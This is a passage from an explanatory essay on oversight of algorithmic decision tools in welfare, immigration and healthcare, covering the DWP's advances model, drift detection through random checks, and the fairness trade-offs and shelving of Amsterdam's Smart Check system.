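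Much of the software that hospitals and insurers use does not go through FDA review. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from device law, if it does not analyse images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A developer could try to qualify a language model for the exemption by having it give reasons for its advice, although those reasons may not reflect how the model produced the advice. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model without FDA clearance. Programs that decide whether an insurer pays, such as PxDx, are generally outside device law because they neither diagnose nor treat anyone.

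### Britain's public register

Disclosure lets outsiders look for what an authority has missed. British departments are supposed to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 125 records in April 2026, all but nine published since the start of 2025.

The register has grown, but government guidance, not legislation, makes publication mandatory. The Home Office's two asylum tools are still missing from it, as Open Rights Group found. Departments can also withhold details, using the same exemptions as in freedom of information law. Someone refused a document under that law can complain to a regulator, but no one can do so about a redacted register entry.

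The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments for people waiting for their first regular benefit payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to staff, who approve or reject them. The department redacted 17 fields in its record for the model, covering how much data the model uses, how the department collects that data and who else receives it.

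MPs and campaigners got more useful information by other means. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the department said that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million. The department did not say what the model cost. Its fairness analysis found that the model referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, but that staff rejected the same share of referrals in both groups. People aged 35 and over were also more likely to be referred, and their referrals were less likely to be correct. The department said the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it.

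The equal rejection rates for British and foreign nationals are reassuring only if staff judge both groups equally well. The department could not test for bias on most other protected characteristics, including race, because it lacked the data. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier version of the analysis also found disparities by disability and marital status, but that redactions hid which groups the model was wrongly selecting.

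### Detecting drift when outcomes arrive late

A register entry describes a system at one moment, so an authority also needs to watch for drift. The earliest signs are changes in the inputs and scores. If Marku's authority flagged 11% of applicants last year and flags 16% this year, its applicants or its records have changed. That is a reason to investigate but does not show that the model is making more mistakes. The model can also become less accurate without any change in the scores. If a bank collapse in Marku's country made people with the same age, city and travel history more likely to overstay, the model would still give them the same scores.

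To detect that, the authority needs data on outcomes, which takes time to collect. If a visa lasts six months and has a 30-day allowance after expiry, it takes about seven months to learn whether somebody overstayed. An official who compares everyone admitted in January with everyone admitted in May will see fewer overstays in the May group simply because fewer of their visas have expired. A fair comparison looks at both groups the same number of months after admission.

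An authority cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have overstayed. Admitting a random sample of flagged applicants would solve this, but a government may not agree to it. Comparing officers who approve different shares of applicants is a partial substitute. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 flagged files at random. One approves 400 people, of whom 24 overstay. The other approves 600, of whom 60 overstay. If the second officer approves everyone the first would, plus 200 more, those 200 people account for 36 overstays, a rate of 18%. The authority can track this rate from year to year, but it does not cover applicants whom both officers would refuse.

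Welfare offices can check unflagged cases more easily, because they can review a claim without stopping the payment. Suppose an office has 100,000 claims and its model flags 5,000. Reviewers find errors in 1,500 of those. They also check a random 1,000 of the other 95,000:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 5,000 flagged claims | 1,500 (30%) | 1,500 (30%) |
| Errors in 1,000 random unflagged claims | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |
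| Estimated errors in all unflagged claims | 4,750 | 7,600 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 24% | 16% |

If F is the number of errors found among flagged claims, U the number of unflagged claims and r the error rate in the random sample, then

sensitivity ≈ F / (F + r × U)

An office that checked only flagged claims would not notice that the model was now missing far more errors. The random sample is large enough to show a change of this size, even though the first year's estimate of 4,750 missed errors could plausibly be off by about 1,250 in either direction. The random claims are also valuable for retraining because the model did not select them.

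The DWP has no such programme of random checks for advances. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the department could only estimate that the remaining fraud in 2024–25 was between nothing and £60 million. The model directly saves at most about £1.7 million a year, so it may be catching nearly all the fraud that reaches it or less than 3%.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam did much of what such critics ask for, then abandoned its model. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after a national childcare benefits scandal, in which a self-learning model flagged foreign nationals for possible fraud more often than Dutch citizens. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes families who lost their homes because of the authorities' demands.

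Amsterdam's Smart Check system was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of cases, and avoid bias. It gave its documents, code and test results to journalists, who describe the project in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. The developers' model adds up the separate effects of 15 inputs, which do not include gender or ethnicity, and sends every application that scores above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators can ask for bank statements, call people to meetings and visit their homes.

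The training data came from past investigations, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices. The city also admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Between the first version and the live pilot, the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for the first version show why the city had to decide what it meant by fairness:

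| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures conflict because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants had been labelled investigation-worthy (the figures imply about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants). Suppose a model caught 60% of the investigation-worthy cases in each group and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. Of the applicants it flagged, 36% of the Dutch and 25% of the non-Dutch would be mistakes.

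The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in arguing that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But no imperfect model can equalise every measure when the underlying rates differ.

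From June to August 2023 the city used the revised model on all new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the system.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real applicants because cases worth investigating were so common in the training data. This may explain the extra investigations, and raising the threshold would have reduced the number of applicants flagged. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. Three months of applications may also have been too few to distinguish some of these gaps from chance.

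### Why Amsterdam could stop

Developers could see how each input affected the model's score, but they discovered the reversal only by counting mistaken flags in each group. They could do this because they had chosen the measure in advance and recorded what investigators found. They still could not tell how often the investigators were wrong.

The city had also allowed for stopping the project. It wrote in its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. The people who had built the system did not make that decision. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach. Elected councillors and a council representing people on benefits were more doubtful.

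Accounts differ on why the pilot ended. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, it produced positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Lighthouse's account of the pilot's performance is more convincing because it uses counts supplied by the city, but those counts cannot show what persuaded the councillors. If they would have stopped even a successful model, the case is better evidence of political control than of effective testing.

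### The UK welfare department's trial

In November 2026 the DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether claimants are receiving the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will decide every case and that the department will keep some of the criteria confidential.

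Less than a month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation, but it gave the MP no information about the trial or the advances model.

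There is a good case for better selection of which benefit claims to review. Overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024–25, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The Department for Work and Pensions carries out more than a million reviews a year, and claimants have 14 days to produce evidence or risk losing their benefit, according to Polish Express's *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. If a model raised that rate to 30%, the department could find 210,000 errors with 700,000 reviews instead of a million, and spare 300,000 people the process.

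The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, says it will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. Unlike Amsterdam, the department has not given outsiders the code or the results by group. It could still publish the success rate it expects, the largest gap between groups it would accept and when it will decide. It should also choose some claims at random during the trial to compare the model with chance as well as with its present method.

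### Cost, gaming and confidentiality

Random checks take staff away from suspicious cases and burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the example above, though, 1,000 random checks add only a fifth to the 5,000 reviews the office already does. Staff can reduce the burden on claimants by starting with records the office holds and contacting them only if something does not match. Without random checks, an office may keep paying for a model that misses most errors.

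Officials also worry that fraudsters will exploit whatever they publish about a model. As with IPIC, this risk can justify withholding an exact threshold or an input that people can easily falsify, but not how much data the model uses or which age groups it wrongly selects. Random checks also make gaming the model less worthwhile, because a fraudster who has learned how to get a low score may be reviewed anyway.

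Authorities can protect suppliers' secrets and claimants' privacy more easily than they sometimes suggest. An agency can test a secret model by sending it cases and recording its answers. The agency should keep the correct answers to itself so that the supplier cannot tune the model to them. Amsterdam protected applicants' data by running Lighthouse's tests on its own computers and returning only totals for each group. Lighthouse's journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor working inside the office, under the same duty of confidentiality as its staff, could check the individual records.
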